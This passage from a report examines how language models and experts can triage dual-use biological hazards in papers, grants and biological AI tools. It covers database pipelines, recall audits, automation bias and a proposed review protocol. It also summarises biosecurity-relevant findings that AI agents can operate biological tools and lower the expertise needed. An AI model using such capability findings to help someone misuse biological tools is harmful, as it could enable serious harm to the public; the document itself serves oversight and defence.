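No preprint server appears to have announced that it screens papers for hazard with a language model. Sharma and colleagues report that bioRxiv's dual-use policy, like those of journals, has not changed meaningfully since the rise of generative AI. They also report that journals earlier tried having authors disclose dual-use oversight in a free-text box, but this put the whole burden on authors and didn't capture how anyone had assessed the risk.

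Funders have more reason to automate because the US government now requires them to find dangerous proposals that applicants failed to declare. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has so far relied on people to do this. In June 2025, it gave grant holders until the end of the month to search their own projects for dangerous gain-of-function research that the agency had overlooked (NIH, 2025). NIH has not published an estimate of how many such projects the grant holders missed.

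NIH does use automated text scanning, but to flag grants that may be out of line with the agency's priorities (NIH, 2025). Under that guidance, staff should then examine each flagged item individually. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* reports that the tool searches for certain phrases and that employees found the reviews slow and tedious. One described a colleague spending hours on a review with a single researcher. A program director told Government Executive (2026) that requiring the tool made the scrutiny of grants more systematic. An NIH spokesperson replied that the agency relies on longstanding review processes and weighs scientific merit, health priorities, available funds and federal requirements. There don't seem to be any public figures on how often the scan is wrong.

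### The open-science objection

Many scientists object to routine flagging because it could slow or discourage legitimate work without making anyone safer. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* argues that dual-use controls in general are likely to limit some science inappropriately, with an uncertain effect on security, because it is hard to predict how a malicious person would use a particular result. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes a related worry that treating research as a security threat moves it from ordinary politics into emergency politics, where democratic rules may not apply.

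Automation adds to these worries because a tool that can search every abstract for one kind of content can also search for other kinds. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that others could use such tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. NIH's phrase scan shows how easily a funder can search its grants for whatever its leadership wants to examine, though the scan wasn't designed to find hazards.

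A flag can also have consequences before anyone has assessed the work. After the May 2025 executive order on dangerous research, NIH's leadership asked its infectious-disease institute for a list of projects that might meet the order's definition. In a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says the institute's staff drew up a list, then cut it down to the projects they judged actually dangerous. The leadership called this inappropriate and ordered a temporary pause of every project on the full list. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), such projects were still on hold more than a year later.

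The leadership in effect treated the triage output as an assessment, which affects where to set the threshold. Many false flags are acceptable if each takes an expert an hour to review, but the same screen may do more harm than good if a false flag stops a laboratory's work for a year.

Sharma and colleagues reply that flagging need not restrict anything. They say that flagged preprints are not necessarily dangerous and that their authors did nothing wrong. They propose that authors declare dual-use content with a checkbox, that journals keep abstracts open but limit detailed methods to verified researchers, and that institutional biosafety committees use automated scores to decide what to read first. They add that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research, so many papers may get no other check.

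Self-assessment is a less intrusive option. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) presents a web-based tool that helps researchers judge the dual-use potential of their own work. The tool needs no central list of suspect papers and may teach researchers about the risks. But it can't find work by researchers who never use it or who answer carelessly, and screening is supposed to catch that work.

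Routine flagging is therefore easiest to justify when a flag leads only to a confidential review by an expert. Even *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, which is doubtful about controls, accepts that there should be some process for evaluating research that others could misuse. A journal or funder could answer much of the objection by promising that a flag alone will never delay a paper or a grant, and by publishing how many flags experts later reject. None of the organisations described here appears to have done both.

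## Screening biological AI tools

The best-documented attempt to sort biological AI tools with language models is probably the database that Epoch AI published in 2026. It records each tool's type and the safeguards its developers describe, but it does not rate hazard. RAND plans to use a language model for a first risk screen of new tools but has not yet done so.

### How Epoch AI built its database

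The funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the database, which covers AI models in biology released since September 2024. It also includes leading general-purpose language models, because these can help with biological research. Epoch AI built it in five steps:

1. Software searched two large academic databases and a chemistry preprint server, which returned about 34,000 candidate papers.
2. GPT-5-mini read each title and abstract and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the paper described the training of a relevant model. Epoch AI kept the "maybe" papers because missing a relevant paper would cost more than screening an extra one.
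3. A language model applied a similar test to the full text of the papers that remained.
4. Gemini 3.0 Flash extracted details of each AI model, including its type, training data, availability and safeguards. It had to support most of these with short word-for-word quotations from the paper.
5. A researcher checked every field for 72 "notable" models, such as those with highly cited papers or prominent developers. Staff also checked every entry that reported safeguards.

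The result was 1,196 models. Apart from the safeguards check, 1,124 of them received no dedicated human review.

The quotations make checking much faster, because a person can judge a quoted sentence without rereading the paper. But they don't help that person catch anything the language model missed, such as a safeguard.

### Where the pipeline can lose tools

Epoch AI wanted complete coverage of notable models, so it manually added the ones it already knew. It aimed for broad coverage of the rest. That is reasonable for a database meant to show trends, since missing a few obscure models barely changes the share that are openly available. It could be a serious weakness for hazard triage, because one of the missed tools may be hazardous.

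Some relevant papers are lost before a language model reads anything. The main search looked for papers that combined a phrase for a biological task with a phrase for a method, such as "machine learning". Epoch AI adjusted the terms to find more papers and added a search by concept, but no later step could recover a paper that all of the searches missed.

Epoch AI also left out 165 papers that were available only by individual purchase. They were among 643 papers that had passed the abstract filter but that software could not retrieve. Staff downloaded the other 478 by hand. If each excluded paper had described one eligible model, the database would be missing about 12% of the models it should contain. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the papers would have failed the full-text filter. Even at $50 each, all 165 would have cost about $8,000, a small price for a project looking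 for hazards.

The search also covered only papers, so it would miss a tool released as code or a website without one. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little insight into models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop in-house, but outsiders can't easily get those models to misuse them. A downloadable tool with no paper is more worrying because anyone can use it.

The extraction prompt labels tools that predict the properties of pathogens a high priority and includes the instruction "Do not miss models in this category." Gemini received this instruction only after the two filters had run, so the instruction could not recover papers they had excluded. It may have made Gemini more likely to assign the category, but it does not show how many such tools the pipeline found.

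Epoch AI's report gives no recall, precision or error rate for any stage. Staff revised the extraction prompts over several runs, but the report describes no test of the final versions on fresh papers.

An audit of the filters would take fairly little work, because relevant papers were not very rare. If each model came from one paper, about 3.5% of the candidates were relevant. If a random sample of about 1,600 excluded papers contained no relevant ones, the filters' recall would be at least 95% by the formula in the section on audits. Checking the sample would take about 27 hours at a minute per abstract. Doubtful papers would take longer, and the audit wouldn't cover anything the search had missed.

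Epoch AI could test its automated search by counting how many of the notable models it added by hand also appeared in the search results. Like planting known hazards, this would probably overstate recall for obscure models. Epoch AI could also compare its results with the list of more than 1,100 tools behind the Global Risk Index for the months that both projects cover. However, it took its initial search terms from the organisations that produced the index, so the two searches probably miss some of the same tools.

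### A check that catches only one kind of error

Gemini could report a safeguard that the paper didn't describe, or overlook one that it did. Staff checked every entry with a reported safeguard, so they would have caught the false reports. They rechecked entries without one only among the 72 notable models, so they would have missed any safeguard that Gemini overlooked in the other 1,124.

This affects the database's best-known finding, that only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards. The check could lower that figure by removing false reports of safeguards but could hardly raise it, so 3.2% is closer to a minimum than to an unbiased estimate.

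The published percentages imply that about 38 models have safeguards, and about 25 of those are notable. That leaves roughly 13 among the 1,124 models whose other entries nobody checked. The table shows what the true share of models with safeguards would be if Gemini had missed some in that group.

| Share of models with safeguards that Gemini found among the 1,124 | True number among the 1,124 | True share of all 1,196 models |
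|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 16 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 26 | 4.3% |
| 25% | 52 | 6.4% |

Even if Gemini had missed half of them, the overall figure would rise by only about one percentage point. The conclusion that safeguards are rare is therefore well supported, though the exact percentage is uncertain. Staff could narrow the range by rereading a random 100 of the roughly 1,111 unchecked entries with no reported safeguard. If they found no missed safeguards, they could be 95% confident that the true share with safeguards is below about 6%.

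Gemini's instructions may also have led it to miss one kind of safeguard. They list the removal of dangerous training data, safety tests, formal risk assessments and techniques that block harmful output, but not restrictions on who can use a model, which Epoch AI counts as safeguards in its results. About 3.8% of the models are available only through an online interface that their developers control. Even if all of these counted as restricted, the share of models with safeguards would be at most about 7%.

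Gemini also read only the papers, so it would have missed any safeguard that a developer described elsewhere, such as on a website. The prompt was rightly strict about what counted as a safeguard. A developer's statement that the benefits of release outweighed the risks did not count, because it describes no action.

The 3.2% also combines two very different groups. Among general-purpose language models, 95% have some safeguards, and these make up more than half of all the models with safeguards. Among the other models, the figure is 1.4%, or about 17 models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes an earlier version of the dataset with more than 360 models, fewer than 3% of which had safeguards. The similar overall figures don't show that practice has stayed the same, because the earlier dataset prioritized the most capable, largest or most influential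 recent models.

### Type and safeguards do not measure hazard

Someone could use the database for rough triage by having experts first review the pathogen-related tools that are openly available and have no safeguards. That order is sensible, but Epoch AI did not design or test the database for this purpose, and no field contains a rating of how much a tool could help someone cause harm.

A tool's type is a poor substitute for such a rating. The pathogen category includes tools that predict drug resistance, which could help doctors choose a treatment. A general-purpose biology model might be more useful for causing harm but be in a different category. Epoch AI assigns each model one main category and adds tags for any others that apply, so a screen should at least use the tags too.

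Missing safeguards don't show that a tool is hazardous either, because a tool that can't do anything dangerous doesn't need them. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards it recorded work. Aharony (2026) points out in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that a catalogue can record a model's size, openness and reported safeguards without showing what the model enables. Size may be an especially weak clue, because larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

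A screen that checked only for downloadable weights would treat some tools as more restricted than they are. Only 23% of the models in the database have openly released weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, but 46% share their training data and 28% share their training code. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a skilled user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model from the code and the data.

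### RAND's Risk Index Observatory

RAND's planned observatory would go further and sort tools by potential for misuse. It builds on the Global Risk Index, but most of it is unfinished.

| Part of the project | Status |
|---|---|
| A method for rating tools, with ratings for 57 of them | Published in 2025 as the Global Risk Index |
| A public website, with detailed assessments for trusted governments | In development |
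| A self-assessment calculator for developers | Planned |
| Automated web searches for new tools | Planned for a later stage |
| Triage with a specialised language model, followed by expert review | Planned for a later stage |

RAND gives no dates for these parts. Zakaria presented the observatory as a future project in January 2026, and Aharony wrote in late August that RAND Europe was still developing it, using literature reviews. RAND does not appear to have announced a launch since then.

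The web searches could find tools that have no paper, which Epoch AI's method would miss. RAND does not seem to have published any details of the language model used for triage, or any tests of how well it works.

RAND is unusually well placed to run such a test because it already has expert ratings for 57 tools. If the model flagged all 28 tools rated red or amber, RAND could be 95% confident that the model's recall was above about 90%, assuming future tools resemble those 28. The ratings are unlikely to be in the model's training data, because the names of the rated tools are secret. The test would be fair only if RAND had not used the 57 tools to train the model or write its prompt.

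The result would still be weak evidence about ordinary tools. The 57 tools were among the most advanced, and such tools probably have fuller descriptions than most. Even the 29 with neither rating are probably harder to distinguish from hazardous tools than a typical new release would be. RAND would therefore also need experts to check a random sample of the tools the model had set aside.

Developers will enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans into the calculator and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Developers know what an abstract leaves out, so their answers could improve triage if they agreed to share them. But like the Dual-Use Quickscan for researchers, the calculator depends on people choosing to use it and answering carefully. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, and a low score should not exempt a tool from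 triage.

### Why tools need triage again after release

People can modify a tool after its release, whereas a published paper stays much the same. The most common way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 (about one in five) are fine-tuned versions of another model, and 58 of those are based on a single family of protein models. Epoch AI counted only the versions it found in papers, so the true number is probably higher.

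Fine-tuning can give a model abilities that the original lacked, so a harmless rating for the original doesn't automatically apply to fine-tuned versions. Some developers remove dangerous material from their training data as a safeguard, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may restore the capabilities this was meant to exclude. When a model's weights are public, a triage team shouldn't treat filtered training data as a lasting reason to give the model low priority.

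A tool can also become more hazardous without changing. Many biological tools are hard to operate without training in both biology and computing, which limits who could misuse them. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that AI agents that write and run code have made existing biological tools easier to use than they were in mid-2025. A rating based on the assumption that only experts could run a tool may therefore be out of date a year later.

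The Frontier Model Forum warns that an AI agent and a tool may together have capabilities that are not apparent when people evaluate each one separately. It recommends considering both the maturity of the tool and the behaviour of the AI system that operates it.

A team should therefore repeat triage when any of these things happens:

- Someone releases a fine-tuned or otherwise modified version.
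- The developer releases weights, code or data that were previously restricted.
- New software or a new generation of AI agents makes the tool much easier to operate.
- A test shows that the tool, or the model it is based on, can do more than its description suggested.

The last of these is easier to act on if the team records how models are related. Epoch AI's database links each fine-tuned model to its base and records which agents use which models. If experts raised their rating of a widely used base model, the team could look up its recorded descendants and put them back in the queue. The team would still miss versions that nobody had documented.

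Triage is most valuable before a tool is released, because repeating it later can't undo an open release. Carter and Butchello note that when developers publish everything needed to run a model, users can modify and share it without oversight, and some version will probably always remain available. They propose four risk levels for biological tools and would allow full open release only at the lowest. Developers who host a higher-risk tool themselves can monitor its use, keep its safeguards in place, and tighten access if a later triage raises concern.

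### When triage should lead to a capability test

Triage relies on what people have written about a tool, while a capability test involves running the tool on set tasks to see what it can do. Even the Global Risk Index, which uses expert ratings, was partly meant to help choose tools for this kind of testing. Zakaria says one of the index's aims is to help prioritise tools for deeper assessment, including interactive and computational work.

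Testing is worthwhile when experts can't tell from the documents whether a tool has a worrying capability and the answer would change a decision. For example, if a developer plans to release a model's weights and the paper doesn't make clear what the model can do, a test could help determine whether the developer should host the model instead. The test is much less useful if the developer would restrict access whatever the result. Experts also have to consider whether the test would produce dangerous information, and whether they could answer the same question using harmless stand-ins.

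Testing a tool can provide information that its written description doesn't, as a RAND study from June 2026 shows. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading language models could choose a suitable biological tool for a task and, working as agents, operate two tools. Many models scored around 80% on choosing a tool when the question simply described a function, but scores were often between 30% and 70% when it described a realistic research scenario. When operating the tools, the models usually took a reasonable approach, but most couldn't complete the tasks every time, often because of mistakes in handling data.

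Nobody could have learned this from the tools' abstracts, which describe what a tool does but not how reliably an AI agent can run it. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents could reduce the expertise people need to use biological tools and that more targeted testing is warranted. They did not test the agents' designs in a laboratory and had no human participants for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much an agent would help a person.

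The study may also understate what agents can do. The agents worked alone from a single prompt, whereas a person working with them could correct small mistakes along the way. The most advanced commercial models also often refused the tasks, so their scores partly reflect refusals rather than ability. But the researchers had already installed the tools, so the study didn't test whether the agents could do that themselves.

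A low test score is not enough to clear a tool. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) says that low performance helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers made an adequate effort to draw it out. Changing how much reasoning a model does can also change its score, and evaluators don't always report that setting.

NTI distinguishes tests of what a system can do from tests of its safeguards and from uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. None of these directly measures biological risk. To infer that risk has risen, experts must specify who might misuse the tool, in what setting and by what route. They also need evidence that the capability would remove an obstacle on that route or make the harm worse. A high score is weak evidence of increased risk if the person would still lack materials, practical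 skill or a laboratory.

When a flagged tool is sent for testing, the expert who requests the test should state, in addition to the score, which capability is in doubt, who the assumed user is and which decision depends on the result. Otherwise, testers may choose something that is easy to measure but unrelated to why the tool was flagged.

Few biological tools have had such tests. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database have any reported evaluation of dangerous capabilities before release. That is about 28 models, of which roughly 19 are general-purpose language models and about nine are not. Aharony likewise finds little published work that directly measures the security-relevant capabilities of biological models.

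Each new test would also help improve triage, because it provides direct evidence about a particular capability, while most hazard labels are expert opinions based on descriptions. If a team tested a few randomly chosen tools that its screen had set aside, it could find out whether the screen was missing capabilities that the descriptions didn't mention.

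## Dividing the work between models and experts

What a triage system misses depends on both the model and how a team combines the model's answers with people's judgments. Systematic reviewers have tried five main designs.

| Design | Who reads what | Rule for setting an item aside | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A model scores everything, and people read from the top | It ranks below the point where people stop | People may stop too early |
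| Model as second reader | A person and a model both read everything | The person excludes it, after looking again at any disagreement | Saves at most half the human reading |
| Either reader keeps it | Two or more readers, human or model, work separately | Every reader excludes it | More false flags |
| Several models must agree | Models read everything, and people read what the models dispute | All the models exclude it | Nobody sees the errors that the models share |
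| Disagreements go to an expert | An expert reads only what two earlier readers dispute | Both readers exclude it, or the expert does | The expert never sees their shared errors |

### Ranking and second readers

Ranking tools are already in common use. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* describes a test on 4,690 records from a review of dementia care. The reader could stop only after screening more than 10% of the records and finding 50 irrelevant ones in a row. As the section on audits showed, a run of 50 irrelevant items does not reliably show that nothing relevant remains. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* also raises the concern that a record's position in the ranking may influence whether a reader includes it. An expert who knows that an item came from the bottom of the list will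 expect it to be harmless. Ranking is therefore better for deciding which flags experts read first than for deciding which items nobody reads.

If a model is the second reader, a person still reads every item. Godhwani and Benrimoh estimate that this would cut the human time on their larger review from 129 hours to 64.5, at 30 seconds per abstract. The saving comes from having one person read instead of two, and it doesn't show that the model finds what the second person would have found. Their best pair of models found only 31 of the 71 relevant studies. Single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies in the randomised trial described earlier. If a person misses that share and the models' errors are independent of the person's, the person and the models together would miss about 7% (0.13 × 0.56), compared with about 3% for pairs of people in that trial.

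Other models do better. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports a recall of 86.6%, about the same as that of human reviewers, although the humans were better at rejecting irrelevant papers. *PARIS* (2026) cites a benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues in which 18 models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, depending strongly on how the criteria were worded. A large cut doesn't by itself show that a model screens well, because one model in that benchmark excluded every record it classified.

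### What the "either reader" rule gains

Suppose two readers each have a recall of 83%, so each misses 17% of the relevant items. If they keep an item whenever either of them wants it, they lose only the items that both miss:

combined recall = 1 − (share the first reader misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If the two readers' errors are independent, the second reader misses 17% of the items the first missed, and combined recall is 1 − 0.17 × 0.17, or 97%. If the second reader misses half of those items, combined recall is 91.5%. If both readers miss exactly the same items, combined recall stays at 83%, the same as for one reader alone.

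Figalová and colleagues applied this rule to pairs of screens in their gaze review. Nearly all the individual screens in the table below had a recall of 82% to 84% (Gemini 3 had 77%). The fourth column shows how many of the 316 eligible papers each pair would have missed if the two screens' errors had been independent.

| Pair | Records kept | Eligible papers missed | Expected misses if independent | Combined recall |
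|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and students | 647 | 6 | 10 | 98.1% |
| Lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 762 | 6 | 9 | 98.1% |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 9 | 9 | 97.2% |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 20 | 10 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 820 | 21 | 13 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 548 | 40 | 9 | 87.3% |

Replacing the students with GPT-5.4 lost three more eligible papers and left the amount of full-text reading almost unchanged. The students had spent about 27 hours on screening, while the GPT-5.4 run needed an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of human attention. For many reviews, the time saved would justify losing three more papers.

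The results for the three pairs that include the lead are probably inflated, because the lead also decided which papers were eligible. The students and GPT-5.4 had no such advantage, and they shared twice as many misses as they would if their errors were independent. Their 93.7% may be a more realistic guide to what a model adds to a trained reader. Running one model twice is the weakest of these options, although it produced the fewest records to read.

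The rule also adds false flags. In the worked example with 100 hazards among 100,000 items, one screen flagged about 2,098 harmless items. Two equally good screens with independent errors would flag about 4,150 and catch about three more hazards. Catching each extra hazard would take about 640 extra expert reviews, so the second screen is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 640 times as bad as a wasted review.

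When a pair of readers keeps everything that either one keeps, one lenient reader can let too much through. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have done this in Mäntylä and colleagues' review of software testing in industry, so the team kept a paper only if all three of its models agreed. That left 43 papers, including 30 of the 33 that the researcher had kept. Losing three papers was acceptable in a rapid review meant to show only the most notable cases, but the same rule would be dangerous in hazard triage.

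### The 66 combinations tested on Cochrane reviews

Sanghera and colleagues tested many more combinations, using the 23 Cochrane reviews described earlier. On their small set of 800 records, 66 combinations found every relevant study under the "either reader" rule. Of these, sixty paired two models and six paired a model with a person. The highest precision among the 66 was 0.458.

Eleven combinations reached that precision, all of which included GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion. GPT-3.5 alone found every relevant study at the same precision, 0.458. So in the best combinations, adding a second reader, whether a model or a person, changed neither recall nor precision.

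Sanghera and colleagues report that on the full search results of 119,695 records, precision fell to 0.145 at most, and the combinations cut the workload by between 38% and 99%. The largest cut, 99.11%, is hard to reconcile with perfect recall. If it means the share of records excluded, it would leave about 1,065 records, which at a precision of 0.145 could include at most about 154 of the 271 relevant studies. GPT-3.5 alone excluded about 42% of the records, and adding another reader under this rule can only reduce that share. A team that insists on perfect recall from a combination like this should expect savings near the bottom of the range.

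The researchers tested only pairs of models on the full results because the three people had read only the 800 records. The study therefore did not test a model paired with a person at a realistic prevalence, although that pairing matters most for hazard triage.

Adding models doesn't always improve screening. Zabaleta and Lin tried several ways of combining models for full-text screening, and none beat the best single model.

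### Excluding only when every model agrees

Requiring several models to agree before excluding an item applies the "either reader" rule to models, except that a person then decides the disputed items. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tested a version in which software accepts a decision to include or exclude an item only when three models from different families agree on it.

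Three reviewers first screened 249 of 2,514 records separately, and their agreement was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48). After discussing their differences and refining the criteria, they screened another 222 and reached an alpha of 0.82. The team then rewrote its prompt 22 times until GPT-4 matched the agreed decisions well across all 471 records, and gave the final prompt to Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro 1.0.

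The three models agreed on 402 of the 471 records. Among those 402, they wrongly excluded one relevant record and wrongly included four irrelevant ones. The published figures imply that roughly one in five of the disputed records was relevant, compared with one in 349 of those all three models excluded. Disagreement between models is evidently a good guide to where human reading is most useful.

The models agreed on 1,647 of the remaining 2,043 records. One reviewer classified the other 396 without seeing the models' answers. The reviewer disagreed with the models' majority vote in 120 cases, which a subject expert helped settle. The team counts 1,458 human decisions, 71% fewer than the 5,028 that two people reading every record would have made. That count assumes two people read the first 471 records, but three did, so the reduction is about 62%.

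As an extra check, one reviewer read all 1,647 records on which the models had agreed. Across these and the earlier 402, the models had excluded two of the 237 relevant records. This is impressive for models that are now old, but it comes from one review and mostly from one person's judgment.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues also applied the rule to four datasets from other teams, known as Bannach-Brown, Meijboom, Menon and measles. The figures below cover only the records on which all three models agreed. The last row includes the records in the row above it.

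| Dataset | Models agreed on | Recall | Precision | Alpha | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 157 of 200 | 97% | 96% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Meijboom | 75 of 132 | 100% | 64% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Menon | 106 of 173 | 85% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Measles | 1,633 of 1,998 | 88% | 93% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Own review, first sample | 402 of 471 | 98% | 92% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Own review, all agreed records | 2,049 of 2,499 | 99% | 84% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

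Of the relevant records on which the models were unanimous, they wrongly excluded 12% in the measles data and 15% in the Menon data. The method includes a safety check, and in the suggested version a team returns to human screening if alpha is below 0.8 or F1 is below 0.9. Under that rule, a team would have returned to human screening for Meijboom, where the models missed nothing, and kept using the models for Menon, where they missed the most. Alpha and F1 treat a miss and a false alarm alike, so a hazard team should base the decision on recall instead.

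*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends a cheaper variant, in which a team runs one model several times, automates only the unanimous decisions and checks a sample of those. If misses recur as often as they did in the repeated GPT-5.4 runs, this variant would leave most of them among the excluded items.

All these designs can miss errors that the models share. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* points out that if two models both confidently reject a relevant study, nothing prompts a person to look. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review that used two models working blind to each other, warns that models can agree closely with each other and much less with people. Agreement between models helps decide which studies people should check, but only checking a sample of the excluded studies can show which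 relevant ones both models missed.

### Whether experts defer to the model

People may go along with a verdict the model has already given instead of judging the item on its merits, a tendency known as automation bias. Every design so far assumes that this does not happen. No published experiment seems to have measured how often screeners accept wrong model verdicts on abstracts, and none has done so for hazard triage. The evidence comes from other tasks.

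The closest task is probably labelling text by theme. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label quotations, mainly from community conversations about health and vaccines. About 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were also chosen by a majority of the workers who had not seen its suggestions. Among workers who had seen them, the figure was between 81% and 87%. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster.

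Deference like this also inflates a model's scores. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A hazard team would probably overestimate a model's recall in the same way if it used labels from experts who had seen the model's verdicts.

Expertise reduces deference to AI but may not remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% of cases right when the AI's rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

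*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with no stake in the result. Experts triaging hazards would have a stake, but their judgments would be unusually uncertain, and they would have no later outcome to check them against.

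The type of error also affects whether people catch it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. A wrong hazard verdict is usually an error of the second kind. Participants also rejected fewer suggestions, including wrong ones, when they had to correct the figures they rejected. A form that asks experts for a written explanation only when they overrule the model would similarly discourage them from overruling it. Offering participants a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

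Having people edit a model's answers may therefore add less than it seems to. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites a test in which people corrected a model's relevance labels for search results, with no obvious benefit over using the model alone.

### When nearly every flag is false

Experts can err in the other direction by dismissing a correct flag. At a precision of 4%, they would reject about 22 flags for each one they confirm, and might come to expect every item to be harmless. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising research on automation, reports that false alarms often cause people to stop using a system's warnings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

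Neither work measures how hundreds of false hazard flags affect experts, and no experiment on screening seems to have tested this. The loss could be large. In the worked example, the screen passes about 97 hazards to experts. If they recognise 90% of them, they find 87. If tedium reduces that to 70%, they find 68, and the 19 extra misses far outnumber the three hazards that a second screen would have gained. A team can measure the effect by slipping known hazards into the queue and comparing the share that experts recognise early in a session with the share they recognise late.

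### Showing the model's reasons

Many screening tools show people why the model reached its decision. The *TiAb Review Plugin*, for example, displays the model's probability, reasons and highlighted passages next to the abstract during manual review.

Users tend to like this. In a pilot for *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), three expert reviewers rated nearly all the explanations clear and agreed with the system on 91% of decisions. The average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one minute. The pilot can't show whether the reviewers were checking the articles faster or had mostly stopped checking them, because either would produce high agreement and short reading times.

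Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A reason that points to a sentence in the abstract is easy to check, but checking a claim that the work would give a novice little practical help is about as hard as answering the original question.

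A model's reasons can also help people correct their mistakes, as they did for some of the screeners in the study by Mäntylä and colleagues. Whether experts judge before or after seeing the model's output probably matters most. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's answer if they have to decide before seeing it. An expert who records a verdict and then reads the model's reasons can still catch an oversight, and the team can measure the screen against a first verdict that the model didn't influence.

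### A protocol for hazard triage

The following protocol puts these findings together for a journal, funder or tool database.

1. Several experts label a shared sample separately, discuss their differences and refine the criteria. They repeat this with fresh items until they agree well enough to test a model against their decisions.
2. Two models from different companies judge each item separately. Each answers "clear concern", "possible concern", "no concern" or "cannot tell".
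3. Software assigns one of three levels. An item is *urgent* if either model answers "clear concern", and *set aside* only if both answer "no concern". Everything else is *routine*, including refusals, technical failures and items without an abstract.
4. Experts read all urgent and routine items, plus a random sample of those set aside. The team mixes the levels in each batch, adds a few known hazards, and hides the models' answers.
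5. The expert records a verdict and a one-sentence reason, using the same form for "hazardous" and "harmless". Only then does the expert see the models' reasons. The expert may change the verdict, and the team keeps both versions.
6. If an expert clears an urgent item, a second expert reads it without knowing the first verdict. A third decides if they differ.
7. The team logs the model and prompt versions, the criteria, each answer, each verdict and the dates.
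8. A flag alone has no consequences for the author. If experts confirm a concern, the author can reply and can appeal to an expert who had no part in the decision.
9. Only named staff can see results for individual items. The team publishes totals.

Some of these elements have much better support than others.

| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| Experts agree on criteria first | Screening: agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.82 in the study by Hilkenmeier and colleagues |
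| Set aside only if both models agree | Screening: pairs missed fewer papers than single readers in the study by Figalová and colleagues |
| Three levels | Screening supports sending disputed items to people, but separating urgent from routine rests on judgement alone |
| Unclassifiable and refused items go to people | Screening practice, plus the sequence test in which refusals were concentrated among toxin stand-ins |
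| Blind reading | Experiments on other tasks, including those by Schroeder and colleagues |
| Same form for both verdicts | One experiment on another task, by Beck and colleagues |
| Second expert for cleared urgent items | Screening: two people missed fewer papers than one |
| Record of each decision | Mostly judgement, with some evidence that written reasons are reusable |
| Appeal for authors | Judgement alone |
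| Restricted access to results | Judgement alone |

Ordinary screening offers precedents for handling items that a model refuses. Sanghera and colleagues counted error messages and content warnings as "include". In the study by Hilkenmeier and colleagues, Gemini refused 15 records containing terms such as "child trafficking", and people reviewed these along with the disputed records.

The log is partly for audits. The *TiAb Review Plugin* already records the model, settings, prompt version, criteria and time of each run. The experts' written reasons may also improve the screening. When Zabaleta and Lin added researchers' reasons to the examples in a full-text prompt, the average F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision, rose from 0.551 to 0.633.

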